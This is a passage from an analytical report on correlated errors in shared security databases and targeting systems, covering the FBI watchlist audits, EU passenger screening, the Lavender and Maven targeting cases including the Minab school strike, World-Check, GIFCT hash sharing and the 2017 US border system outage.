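In the field-office sample, 58 per cent of the people should have come off the list. If the same was true of all 23,911 entries, roughly a fifth of the FBI's entries were unjustified. However, the 101 people came from only 29 investigations, so a few badly kept files could have changed the result considerably, and the headquarters sample was worse.

The estimate also covers only a small part of the list. At the end of 2008 the watchlist held more than 1.1 million entries, and the FBI's 68,669 made up about 6 per cent of them. Many people had several entries under different names, and the Screening Center put the number of individuals at about 400,000. Even if 35 per cent of them had been wrongly listed, the total would have been about 140,000, fewer than the ACLU suggested.

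Many of the unjustified entries had been correct at first, but the FBI had later closed its investigation of the suspect without removing the name. The 59 people in the field-office sample had stayed on the list an average of 1,112 days, or about three years, too long. Two of them were dead. Police and screening officers had encountered ten of the others 49 times, and the Secret Service had encountered one at the White House before a scheduled meeting with the president.

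Many agents did not realise that the watchlist fed databases used by other agencies, so they did not see how much a new passport number could help a border officer. Members of the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team, who collected fingerprints overseas, did not know that the prints led to watchlist nominations. People who don't know that their work feeds a shared database have little reason to take extra care over it.

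### Fifty thousand names that nobody owned

In the same audit, an FBI official estimated that the bureau had nominated for the watchlist about 50,000 people whose fingerprints had been collected during US military operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Inspector General found that many of these nominations included little or no information to explain the suspicion.

Each name had passed through several organisations, which could make it seem more thoroughly reviewed than it was. The FBI's fingerprint division forwarded the names without assessing them, which it considered the Defense Department's job. It also believed that the Defense Intelligence Agency was sending supporting evidence to the next organisation in the chain, the National Counterterrorism Center, but officials there told the auditors they were not receiving any. The FBI unit that should have reviewed the nominations never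 saw them. Yet the records initially named the FBI as their source, so an officer who saw one would have assumed that the FBI had grounds for suspicion.

The National Counterterrorism Center stopped passing these names to the watchlist in July 2008. That October, the FBI and the Defense Department agreed that the department would submit its own nominations. The audit shows that the agencies relying on the entries could not have known which ones were sound. It does not show that the 50,000 people were innocent. Some were surely fighters, and the military may have held good evidence that it did not pass on.

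The same thing happened on a smaller scale at US embassies, where the auditors looked at eleven people nominated by FBI staff and found that the officials now in those posts did not know why their predecessors had listed them. An entry can therefore become opaque even to the agency that made it, without any secrecy or complex software, because the person who knew the reason has left.

### The Oversight Board's figures

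In January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, reported that about 1.1 million people were on the watchlist, fewer than 6,000 of them US persons (citizens and permanent residents). Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* cites the board's report as evidence that the list needs fundamental reform.

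The number of people on the list had nearly tripled since 2008, from about 400,000. The two totals look the same because the 2008 figure counted entries, while the later one counts people. The total alone doesn't show whether the growth reflects more threats, better sharing between agencies, looser standards or a failure to remove old names.

Court findings come from an unusual minority of those listed. Only about half of one per cent are US persons, and most of the foreigners who make up the rest would struggle to bring a case in the United States. Ibrahim needed an appeal just to establish that she could sue from abroad, and she succeeded because her years at Stanford gave her strong ties to the country.

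The Board also reported that of 370 people who complained in 2022 because they believed they were on the watchlist, only nine were. Most travellers who blame the list for repeated searches are evidently not on it. They may have been picked at random or flagged by some other rule. But some may have been stopped because their name resembled a listed person's, in which case the list still caused the problem.

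Nine of the 370 complainants were on the watchlist, but that proportion is not the list's error rate. It does not show whether those nine belonged there, and people who do not know they are listed do not complain. As a group, the complaints had some basis, since one in 41 of these complainants was on the list, compared with about one in 7,500 people worldwide.

### The FBI's search for predictive tools

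The FBI may soon use AI to add to these records. Reason magazine reported in July 2026 that the bureau had asked companies in March for information about AI tools for the Screening Center, which the second Trump administration had renamed the Threat Screening Center. One of the six requirements was predictive models that compare new data with existing records. Reason concluded that the center wanted AI to help predict who might be a terrorist.

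The passage that Reason quotes describes a narrower system, one that would "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems", meaning it would suggest where else the government might hold data relevant to a record. An analyst could use such a tool to find new suspects or to discover that two records describe the same person. A request for information is an early step that does not commit the FBI to buying anything. The bureau declined to comment.

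Even the narrower use could spread errors. If the model looks for people who resemble those already listed, it will treat an entry that should have been deleted three years ago as an example to match. An analyst might then take the resemblance as new evidence. Reason also reports that the center's focus is moving from Islamist terrorism to domestic dissent, and a model built on older records would be poor at identifying a newly defined threat.

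The FBI asked for documented sources and "traceable lineage" so that users could see where each piece of data came from. With such a record, the agencies in Ibrahim's case could have found every copy of the 2004 entry without searching one database at a time. The system's success will depend on whether it also records the reasons for a listing, which the FBI often could not supply in 2009.

### Passenger records in Europe

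Under the EU's PNR directive, each country has a passenger information unit that compares airline booking data with police databases and with criteria for spotting suspicious journeys. In *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 judgment on the directive, the EU Court of Justice noted that human reviewers found at least five of every six people identified by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. The court cited a 2020 European Commission working document.

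According to the Commission's review, the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on the details of 0.11 per cent to the police or other authorities. By these figures, reviewers rejected 81 per cent of the flags.

Five in six flags were wrong, but fewer than one passenger in 200 was flagged and then cleared. The flags covered serious crimes such as drug trafficking as well as terrorism. Because terrorists are much rarer than smugglers, the base-rate formula implies that a larger share of the terrorism flags would be wrong if the software were equally accurate for both. Both figures also depend on the reviewers' decisions, which may not all have been correct. The units may have dropped some real suspects, and the authorities may have found nothing against many of the 1,100.

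Reviewers rejected four in five flags, which is encouraging in one respect because it shows that they did not simply accept the machine's output. However, many of the flags were probably name matches, which are easier to check than risk scores.

The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It accepted that the large number of false positives limited the system's usefulness, and held that the system's suitability depended essentially on proper human review. The directive already required staff to examine every match individually and barred authorities from relying on automated processing alone for decisions that seriously harm someone. The court added that the units need clear, objective criteria for this review and must document it, and that authorities must give the reviewer's conclusion precedence over the automated result. This last rule matters for shared errors because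 it stops authorities from treating a match that a reviewer has rejected as independent evidence.

The court's ban on self-learning systems supports the same duty, because a reviewer who cannot learn why the software flagged a passenger can only approve the match or guess. The court also held that a person who challenges a decision must be able to learn enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court. The judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and so must the person, except where state security is at stake. This access would have helped Ibrahim challenge a hidden rule, but a transparent rule can still produce a wrong result from a false entry.

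### ETIAS

Each country's unit applies its own PNR criteria, so a bad rule in one country does not necessarily affect travellers in another. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will centralise more of the process. Citizens of about 60 visa-exempt countries will have to apply online before travelling to any of 30 European countries.

The system will compare each application with EU databases on borders, visas, asylum and policing, with INTERPOL records and with a new ETIAS watchlist. EU countries and Europol, the EU's police agency, will add people to this watchlist if they suspect them of terrorism or other serious crime. The system will also apply one central set of screening rules, which compare details such as an applicant's age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with risk indicators.

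If nothing matches, the system will grant the authorisation automatically. The Commission expected this to happen within minutes in about 95 per cent of cases. If something matches, staff at Frontex, the EU border agency, will check that the record concerns the applicant, and officials in a participating country will then decide. An authorisation normally lasts three years.

ETIAS will put 30 countries in much the same position as the ten agencies that shared one list in the earlier example. A traveller refused because of a false entry cannot try another of these countries instead, and a wrongful approval covers travel to all 30. ETIAS is less tightly coupled than the American no-fly list, because a person must make each refusal, the applicant can appeal, and border guards can still turn away someone who holds an authorisation. Contributors must also review their watchlist entries at least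 once a year. If they do, they should catch entries like those that stayed on the American list for three years after the FBI closed the case.

In March 2025 EU interior ministers backed a timetable that put the launch of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, in the last quarter of 2026. For at least six months after that, border guards would not turn travellers away merely for lacking an authorisation. ETIAS therefore has no track record from which to estimate its errors. The PNR judgment does not directly govern ETIAS, because the court was interpreting a different law, but the right to an effective remedy, on which the court based its reasoning about opacity, also applies to ETIAS.

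### Misses and deterrence

Most of this evidence comes from people who objected after being stopped, or from reviewers who rejected a match. Terrorists whom the screening misses are less likely to appear in it, because they have no reason to complain. The EU court acknowledged that automated processing of passenger name records (PNR) can miss people, but had no figure for how often it does.

The 2009 audit is a partial exception, because the auditors started from FBI investigations and checked whether the suspects were on the list. In 15 per cent of the investigations, one or more were not. The Inspector General counted 35 such suspects, and another agency had listed only one of them. Other agencies' listings therefore made up for almost none of the omissions, perhaps because some of the cases concerned domestic terrorism, which other agencies had less reason to know about.

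In at least three of the investigations, someone with the same name as an unlisted suspect entered the United States. Nine more people, whose names matched those of suspects the FBI listed late, tried to cross the border at least ten times before the names were added to the watchlist. The auditors compared only names, so some of these travellers may have been other people. The FBI said that three of the nine had already been in a separate police database that some officers consulted. Where officers checked it, this older and less centralised arrangement partly made up for the main list's failure.

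According to Courthouse News, a later audit by the same office found no suspects missing from the watchlist, although it still found delays and inconsistent instructions. This is an improvement, but it concerns people the FBI was already investigating, and neither audit could count plotters whom nobody suspected.

On Christmas Day 2009, seven months after the first audit, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and his name was in the classified database that feeds the watchlist, but nobody had added it to the watchlist. The White House review also found that a misspelling of his name initially led the State Department to believe he had no valid US visa. A count of wrongly listed people would not have included his case, because he was missing from the list.

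Agencies could learn more about misses by finding the flights that everyone convicted of a terrorist attack or plot took beforehand, and checking whether the system had flagged them. The sample would be small, and if a system had flagged ten of twenty such people, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27 and 73 per cent. The sample would also leave out plotters who were never caught. This check would still provide better evidence about misses than a count of matches, which leaves out everyone the system did not flag.

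Deterrence is harder to measure, because it consists of trips that people decide not to make. A fall in the number of matches could mean that terrorists are staying at home or that they are travelling under clean identities. A group may also replace a known member with a recruit who has no record, in which case the list affects who carries out the attack but does not prevent it.

A terrorist group can also test the system before an attack. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss of MIT analysed the software then used to select American air passengers for extra screening. They pointed out that a cell could send its members on harmless flights, note which of them the software selected, and assign the attack to someone it never selected. Each harmless flight would count as a correct decision in the system's records. Under ETIAS, a member would not need to travel to run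 this test, since a quick approval would suggest that neither the watchlist nor the rules shared by the 30 countries had flagged him.

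## Investigations and reporting on military targeting

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers could make the FBI agent who misfiled her name explain himself under oath, but the victims of a mistaken air strike rarely get that chance. The public learns about such strikes mainly from the military's own inquiries, officers who talk to journalists anonymously, and official denials. Military investigators can read the logs and question the crew, but they work for the organisation they are judging. Anonymous officers may reveal what an inquiry left out, but they may also want another agency to take the blame, and readers can seldom check their claims.

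### The Kunduz hospital

At 2.08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship opened fire on a hospital run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 of the charity's staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). Major General William Hickman led the inquiry, whose report United States Forces-Afghanistan later published as *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that no gunfire had come from the hospital, The Intercept (2016) reported. The American forces believed they were attacking a target about 400 metres away.

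The crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital relied on stored data and a sensor, neither of which showed them what the building was, though no algorithm chose the target. The aircraft's targeting system should have warned them that the coordinates were on the no-strike list, a database of protected sites. According to Krebs, the plane left in such a hurry that its systems did not have the current list, and a communications failure prevented an update in flight. The infrared display could not show colours, so the crew did not see the red cross symbol that might have alerted them. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that US commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack.

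General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence of events at a briefing in November 2015. The coordinates the crew received for the intended target led their sensors to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description from the ground and settled on the hospital. The troops who had called for the strike could not see the hospital or the intended target. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match.

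In principle, the hospital had at least four protections: the onboard warning system, the crew's observation, the troops on the ground and the headquarters. Because the list was missing, the warning system gave no alert, just as it would have given none for a legitimate target. The crew's display could not correct the impression that the target was legitimate, and the troops could confirm only a description that fit two buildings. Only the headquarters had independent information, and to use it, someone had to compare two sets of coordinates within a minute.

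The military disciplined 16 people (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*) but prosecuted none. Its report blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, 2016), and reasoned that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders disagreed. The inquiry is good evidence about the equipment and the sequence of mistakes, since the military had little reason to invent failures that embarrassed it. It is much weaker evidence on whether anyone committed a crime, because the military was judging its own conduct.

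### The Al-Samouni house

On 5 January 2009, Israeli forces fired several projectiles at the Al-Samouni family's house south of Gaza City, killing 21 civilians. They had approved the attack because a drone image appeared to show five men carrying rocket-propelled grenades. According to Krebs, an Israeli military investigation later found that the men had been carrying firewood. Krebs summarizes the finding only briefly and does not say who looked at the image or how much time they had.

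If every approval rests on one person's reading of an image, a misreading can get past all of them. Other information did exist. A United Nations mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone reported that Israeli soldiers had themselves ordered members of the family to gather in the house the day before.

Israeli investigators attributed the attack mainly to the image and its limitations, and nobody faced criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Goldstone's mission had thought the attack might be a war crime. He withdrew that conclusion in 2011 after learning that the image had been misread, but the mission's other three members stood by their report. Krebs objects that blaming the technology cleared the people who had interpreted the drone's ambiguous image.

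A similar mistake preceded a 2025 attack on Nasser hospital in Gaza. Israeli troops mistook a camera in drone footage for a Hamas camera, partly because a towel covered it. Reuters established from visual evidence that the camera was its own and that one of its journalists had long used it. An Israeli military official then told the agency that the troops had acted without the required approval of the senior regional commander. Reporters outside the military could check its interpretation of the footage because the camera belonged to their agency.

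### Lavender and the Gospel

In both of those attacks, people picked out the target from the footage. In the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli software reportedly proposed the targets. The evidence for this is mostly anonymous testimony, remarks by a retired commander and the military's replies.

The Gospel recommends buildings and equipment as targets. It searches surveillance data for things that it associates with the enemy and passes its suggestions to an analyst, who decides whether to send them on. The military has not disclosed what data it uses. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said on the record that the targeting division produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from about 50 per year, and that the military attacked half of them. At that rate, it would have attacked about 550 over the eleven-day war. Other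 reporting attributed to the Gospel only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck. Kohavi's figure may therefore include all the targets the division produced with its new tools, and neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that supports close military ties with Israel, found a flaw in the Gospel's data. Analysts had discarded intelligence on places they examined and judged not to be targets. The system therefore had plenty of examples of targets but lacked the examples it would need to learn to distinguish them from places that only looked like targets. The think tank's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

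Six Israeli intelligence officers told the allied news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender, a system that lists people as potential targets, had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the military approved its sweeping use after checking a sample and finding Lavender 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval".

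If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Twenty seconds is enough time to check that a listed person is male, which the officers said was often the only check, but not to review the intelligence about him.

The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts describe a database that assembled information about named men, followed by an analyst's review. They differ on whether the software identified the men as operatives and whether the review was meaningful. The directives are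 evidence of what the military required, but don't establish whether analysts complied. Testimony from six people is evidence of what some officers did, but it cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were, and Kahn and colleagues, as noted earlier, doubt the early reports of them.

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025, when Gaza's health authorities counted 53,000 deaths. By those figures, named fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead. The military disputed the figures. The figures also can't be used as Lavender's error rate, because some fighters died without Israel identifying them and many strikes did not involve Lavender.

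In 2026, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published details from internal documents about Server in the Sky, software on board Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets as the drone films them. It also decides whether to send the information to a command centre, an air crew or troops on the ground. Documents are better evidence of a system's purpose than recollections are, but these include no measured error rate. An analyst may never learn what the software filtered out, as with the quality filter in Operation Shams II.

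### Separating the model's errors from the policy

People decided how many men the military attacked, where it attacked them and how many neighbours it was willing to kill, and they would have had to make those decisions even with a perfectly accurate list.

The number of names depended on a threshold. One of the officers told +972 that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. The 90 per cent figure would then apply only to the definition and threshold in use when staff checked the sample. If commanders later lowered the threshold to get more names, the share of wrong ones would probably have risen, even with the same software.

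The limits on civilian deaths were also a matter of policy. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. They described strikes on family homes, where junior militants were easier to find, and said the army often used unguided bombs because it did not want to spend expensive ones on these men. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, so the evidence on this point includes more than anonymous testimony.

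A hypothetical example shows how much each factor can matter. Suppose an army bombs 100 men on a list that is 90 per cent accurate, and each bomb also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill ten men wrongly listed as militants and 500 bystanders, a total of 510 people who are not militants. With a perfect list, the army would skip the ten mistaken strikes and the total would fall to 450. If the army kept the flawed list but struck only where it expected one bystander to die, the total would fall to 110.

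Lavender may still have made a permissive policy practical on a much larger scale, even when it identified the right man. An official who had worked on earlier operations told the Guardian that the military had not previously targeted the homes of junior Hamas members. Bombing thousands of such men requires thousands of names and addresses, which analysts would have taken far longer to compile by hand.

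### Maven, from ISIS to Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US research programme in computer vision for the campaign against ISIS, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria. Its software was meant to recognise people and objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, does far more. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how the US military used it in Iran. The system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and drew up attack options, including which munitions to use.

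The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, is relevant to counterterrorism because the US military uses the same platform and databases for both. It was a war between states, and although the United States has listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation since 2019, their naval bases are conventional military targets. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old during the campaign against ISIS in the mid-2010s.

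*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" can mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that staff used it to schedule an attack on a target they had chosen years earlier.

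Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents.

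### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In July, AP (2026) found that there was still no complete list of the dead. Evidence for American responsibility is strong. Just Security cites footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

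The school building had once belonged to that base. Between 2013 and 2016, a new wall separated the two, and the school got its own entrances and painted play areas. It also had a website and appeared in business listings.

According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) therefore passed the record to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking the building as a military target. Officers there turned the entry into coordinates.

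The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the satellite imagery was seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the separate entrances, so old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. Someone also needed to compare the images with the label and notice that a naval building had become a school.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that alerts about outdated intelligence appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. Sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

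Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials and other people who know about the inquiry. Several news organisations independently reported that old data led to the strike, so that finding is fairly reliable. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed the alerts comes from fewer sources, some of whom may work for agencies that would prefer Central Command to take the blame.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. Journalists reported in March that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. A general from outside Central Command took over the investigation and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress whom Cohen cites. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief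 Says*, 2026). In the summer President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible, though he later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

The companies have said little that helps establish what happened. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Amodei's statement shows that a supplier may be unable to find out how a military customer used its model.

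### Did the algorithm cause the error?

O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Only the first two explanations include a sequence of events. Nobody has publicly identified an AI output that made the school a target. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had produced one, according to Air Force Times, and the public still has no answer.

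The evidence so far suggests that AI was not to blame. Investigators had looked at AI models and data-processing programs as possible causes, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, think the compound was already on a list that people had compiled over decades. He adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not known, fixed bases. Some of these people helped build the system or the list, so they have reputations to protect, but their account fits the 2019 note and the old database code.

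This kind of error can occur without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. Checking the databases used to catch such mistakes would not have revealed the error, because they still listed the embassy at its old address, according to testimony by George Tenet, then the CIA's director.

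Minab had the same weakness, because the DIA, Central Command and any software that drew on the target database all started from the same label. Software can make a wrong label look more reliable by displaying it beside current radar and satellite data, even if the software adds no error of its own.

Whether AI sped up the error is harder to determine. The wall had stood for about ten years, so the database's keepers had ample time to correct the entry before anyone used Maven in this war. The base was also an obvious early target, and a slower campaign might have hit the school too. But commanders reportedly ignored the alerts because they were in a hurry, and a system that cuts planning from hours or days to minutes lets commanders act on a long target list before anyone has rechecked it.

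Striking faster also multiplies the harm from a fixed rate of errors in a target list. Suppose that two in every thousand listed targets are really civilian buildings. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit one of these buildings every ten days on average, which leaves time to investigate the first mistake before making a second. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit an average of two that day, and 26 after 13,000 strikes. The American assessment that first linked the Minab strike to old data took up to a week. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to Wall Street Journal figures that The Decoder cites.

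AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, would have revealed the school, and that software can do both for far more sites than analysts can. The military already had computer vision that could compare old and new images of a site, but reviewers usually sent it only the targets they already found suspicious, so it could not catch errors in targets they had not questioned. Running the comparison on every target before a strike would have fixed this, but it would also have produced false alarms for reviewers to sort through.

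These findings apply only partly to counterterrorism. The Minab case offers little evidence of how well software can recognise a militant, because the target was a building that people had labelled long before. The lesson about stale records applies more directly, and people and vehicles move much more often than naval bases do. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

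Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies what the military already does can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but as of early July Central Command had not asked them for a review of Minab, according to Cohen's sources. A US official replied that the independent investigation was intended to replace that review, and that it was taking longer because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

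## Common suppliers, system outages and dependence on technology

Several organisations accepted the out-of-date label on the Minab school because they all worked from one target database. Banks, social media companies and border posts similarly depend on shared services. If a shared service stops working, all its users lose the same check at once. The consequences then depend on each institution's fallback, the procedure it uses when its normal system is unavailable or distrusted.

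### A mosque on a terrorism database

World-Check is a subscription database of people and organisations that its compilers consider a heightened risk because of links to corruption, financial crime or terrorism. Banks use it to vet customers, and governments and police consult it, according to the law firm Brett Wilson (2017). In 2014 HSBC told Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and closed its account. Many other banks then refused the mosque as a customer.

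The mosque had once been notorious for extremist preaching, but its management had run it lawfully since 2005. World-Check still listed it under terrorism, without the mosque's knowledge. Switching banks might not have helped, because 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used World-Check, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database*. The journalist Peter Oborne uncovered the database's role in July 2015, and the mosque sued for libel the following March. Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in court in February 2017, more than two years after the account closed, and agreed to pay £10,000 in damages plus legal costs (The Baron, *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation*, 2017).

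The case is good evidence that the listing was wrong, because the publisher admitted it. The evidence about why the banks acted is slightly weaker. The agreed statement in court described the account closure as a consequence of the listing, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2017). However, HSBC was not a party to the case and never disclosed its reason. A shared listing is still the most likely explanation for so many refusals.

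Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reported that the case revealed World-Check drew largely on open sources, including Wikipedia. This made errors harder for a careful bank to catch, because a compliance officer who doubted an entry and searched the web might have found the article it was based on and taken that as confirmation.

This was a correlated failure because the banks relied on the same label. Each bank kept working normally and lost only one small customer, so it had little reason to look for the mistake. A bank usually pays nothing for wrongly refusing a mosque, but it risks a large fine if it wrongly accepts a terrorist group.

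How often this happened is unknown. A solicitor for the mosque said 25 to 30 others who believed they were listed had contacted her firm, according to IBTimes UK (2017). Some of them may not have been on the database, and some listings may have been justified. Other people may have lost accounts without suspecting World-Check, because it did not notify those it listed.

### Shared fingerprints of terrorist content

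Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in December 2016 that they would share a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The next year they founded an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which came to run the database for a larger group of members.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits that software computes from a file. When one company finds a beheading video, for example, it computes the hash and adds it to the database with a label. The other members compute hashes for files on their own platforms and look for matches. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match copies with small changes, such as cropping or compression. One of the latter, Facebook's PDQ, turns each picture into 256 ones and zeros, and Facebook recommended treating two pictures as the same if no more than about 30 of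 them differ.

After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people repeatedly uploaded altered versions of the video. Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the database so that other companies could block them without having to find each one themselves.

When members share hashes, one member's labelling mistake could spread to the others. News footage and human rights evidence often contain the same scenes as propaganda, and a hash doesn't record why someone posted the picture. Members receive the hash without the original file, so they can check a label only after finding a matching file on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot inspect the entries. The legal scholar evelyn douek warned in 2020 that such arrangements could create "content cartels", in which a few large companies' judgements apply across the internet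 without anyone being clearly accountable for them.

Meta wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to an internal bank of images that its systems removed automatically. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed against the removals and that 98 per cent of them had won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Similarly, copies of Rahinah Ibrahim's record remained elsewhere after she was removed from the no-fly list.

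There is much less evidence of such errors spreading across companies. In a lawsuit filed in 2022, adult performers alleged that someone had put their material into GIFCT's database to suppress it on several platforms. Meta denied the claim, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for it. GIFCT also says that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. That independence would stop many errors from spreading if members review matches carefully, but not if they delete matches automatically. The shared database could therefore plausibly lead several platforms to make the same error, but the public evidence does not establish that this has happened.

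### The US border outage of January 2017

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens arriving travellers with TECS, a platform that compares their details with police records and national security watchlists. TECS failed on 2 January 2017, affecting about 119,774 travellers and forcing 167 airports to use backup procedures. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) investigated the failure.

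CBP was moving TECS from old mainframe computers to newer servers. It deployed a software change on 28 December after testing it with only 34 queries, according to DHS OIG's *Review of CBP Information Technology System Outage of January 2, 2017* (2017). On 2 January, as people flew home after the holidays, the servers received 451,182 queries before CBP switched away from them. Under that load, an error-handling routine sometimes failed to stop, leaving too little computing power for other programs. CBP could not have tested for this properly because its test equipment was much smaller than the live system.

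Airports noticed the slowdown at about 4.15 p.m. Eastern time. Twenty-five minutes later the monitoring software showed that TECS had recovered, but by 5.03 p.m. the system had stopped responding. Staff restarted servers, expecting that to fix the problem, although the plan required them to switch back to the mainframes. A senior official ordered the switch at 8.22 p.m. Airports began to recover about 18 minutes later, and all were back by 10.15 p.m. Most of the outage therefore passed before CBP decided to use a fallback that worked.

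DHS OIG's *CBP’s IT Systems and Infrastructure Did Not Fully Support Border Security Operations* (2017) describes two weaker systems that officers had at the airports.

| What officers could check | Normal system | Web-based backup | Laptop backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names against police and security records | Current records | Records up to the moment TECS failed | An extract 2 to 6 weeks old |
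| Fingerprints and photographs against stored records | Yes | No | No |
| Could work without the network | No | No | Yes |

Officers had to waive all biometric checks. They could still search for a wanted person's name, but could not tell whether someone with a clean passport had given fingerprints under another name. At Miami, about 79 officers reportedly could not reach the web-based backup and used the laptop version, which might not have included people added to the lists in the previous few weeks.

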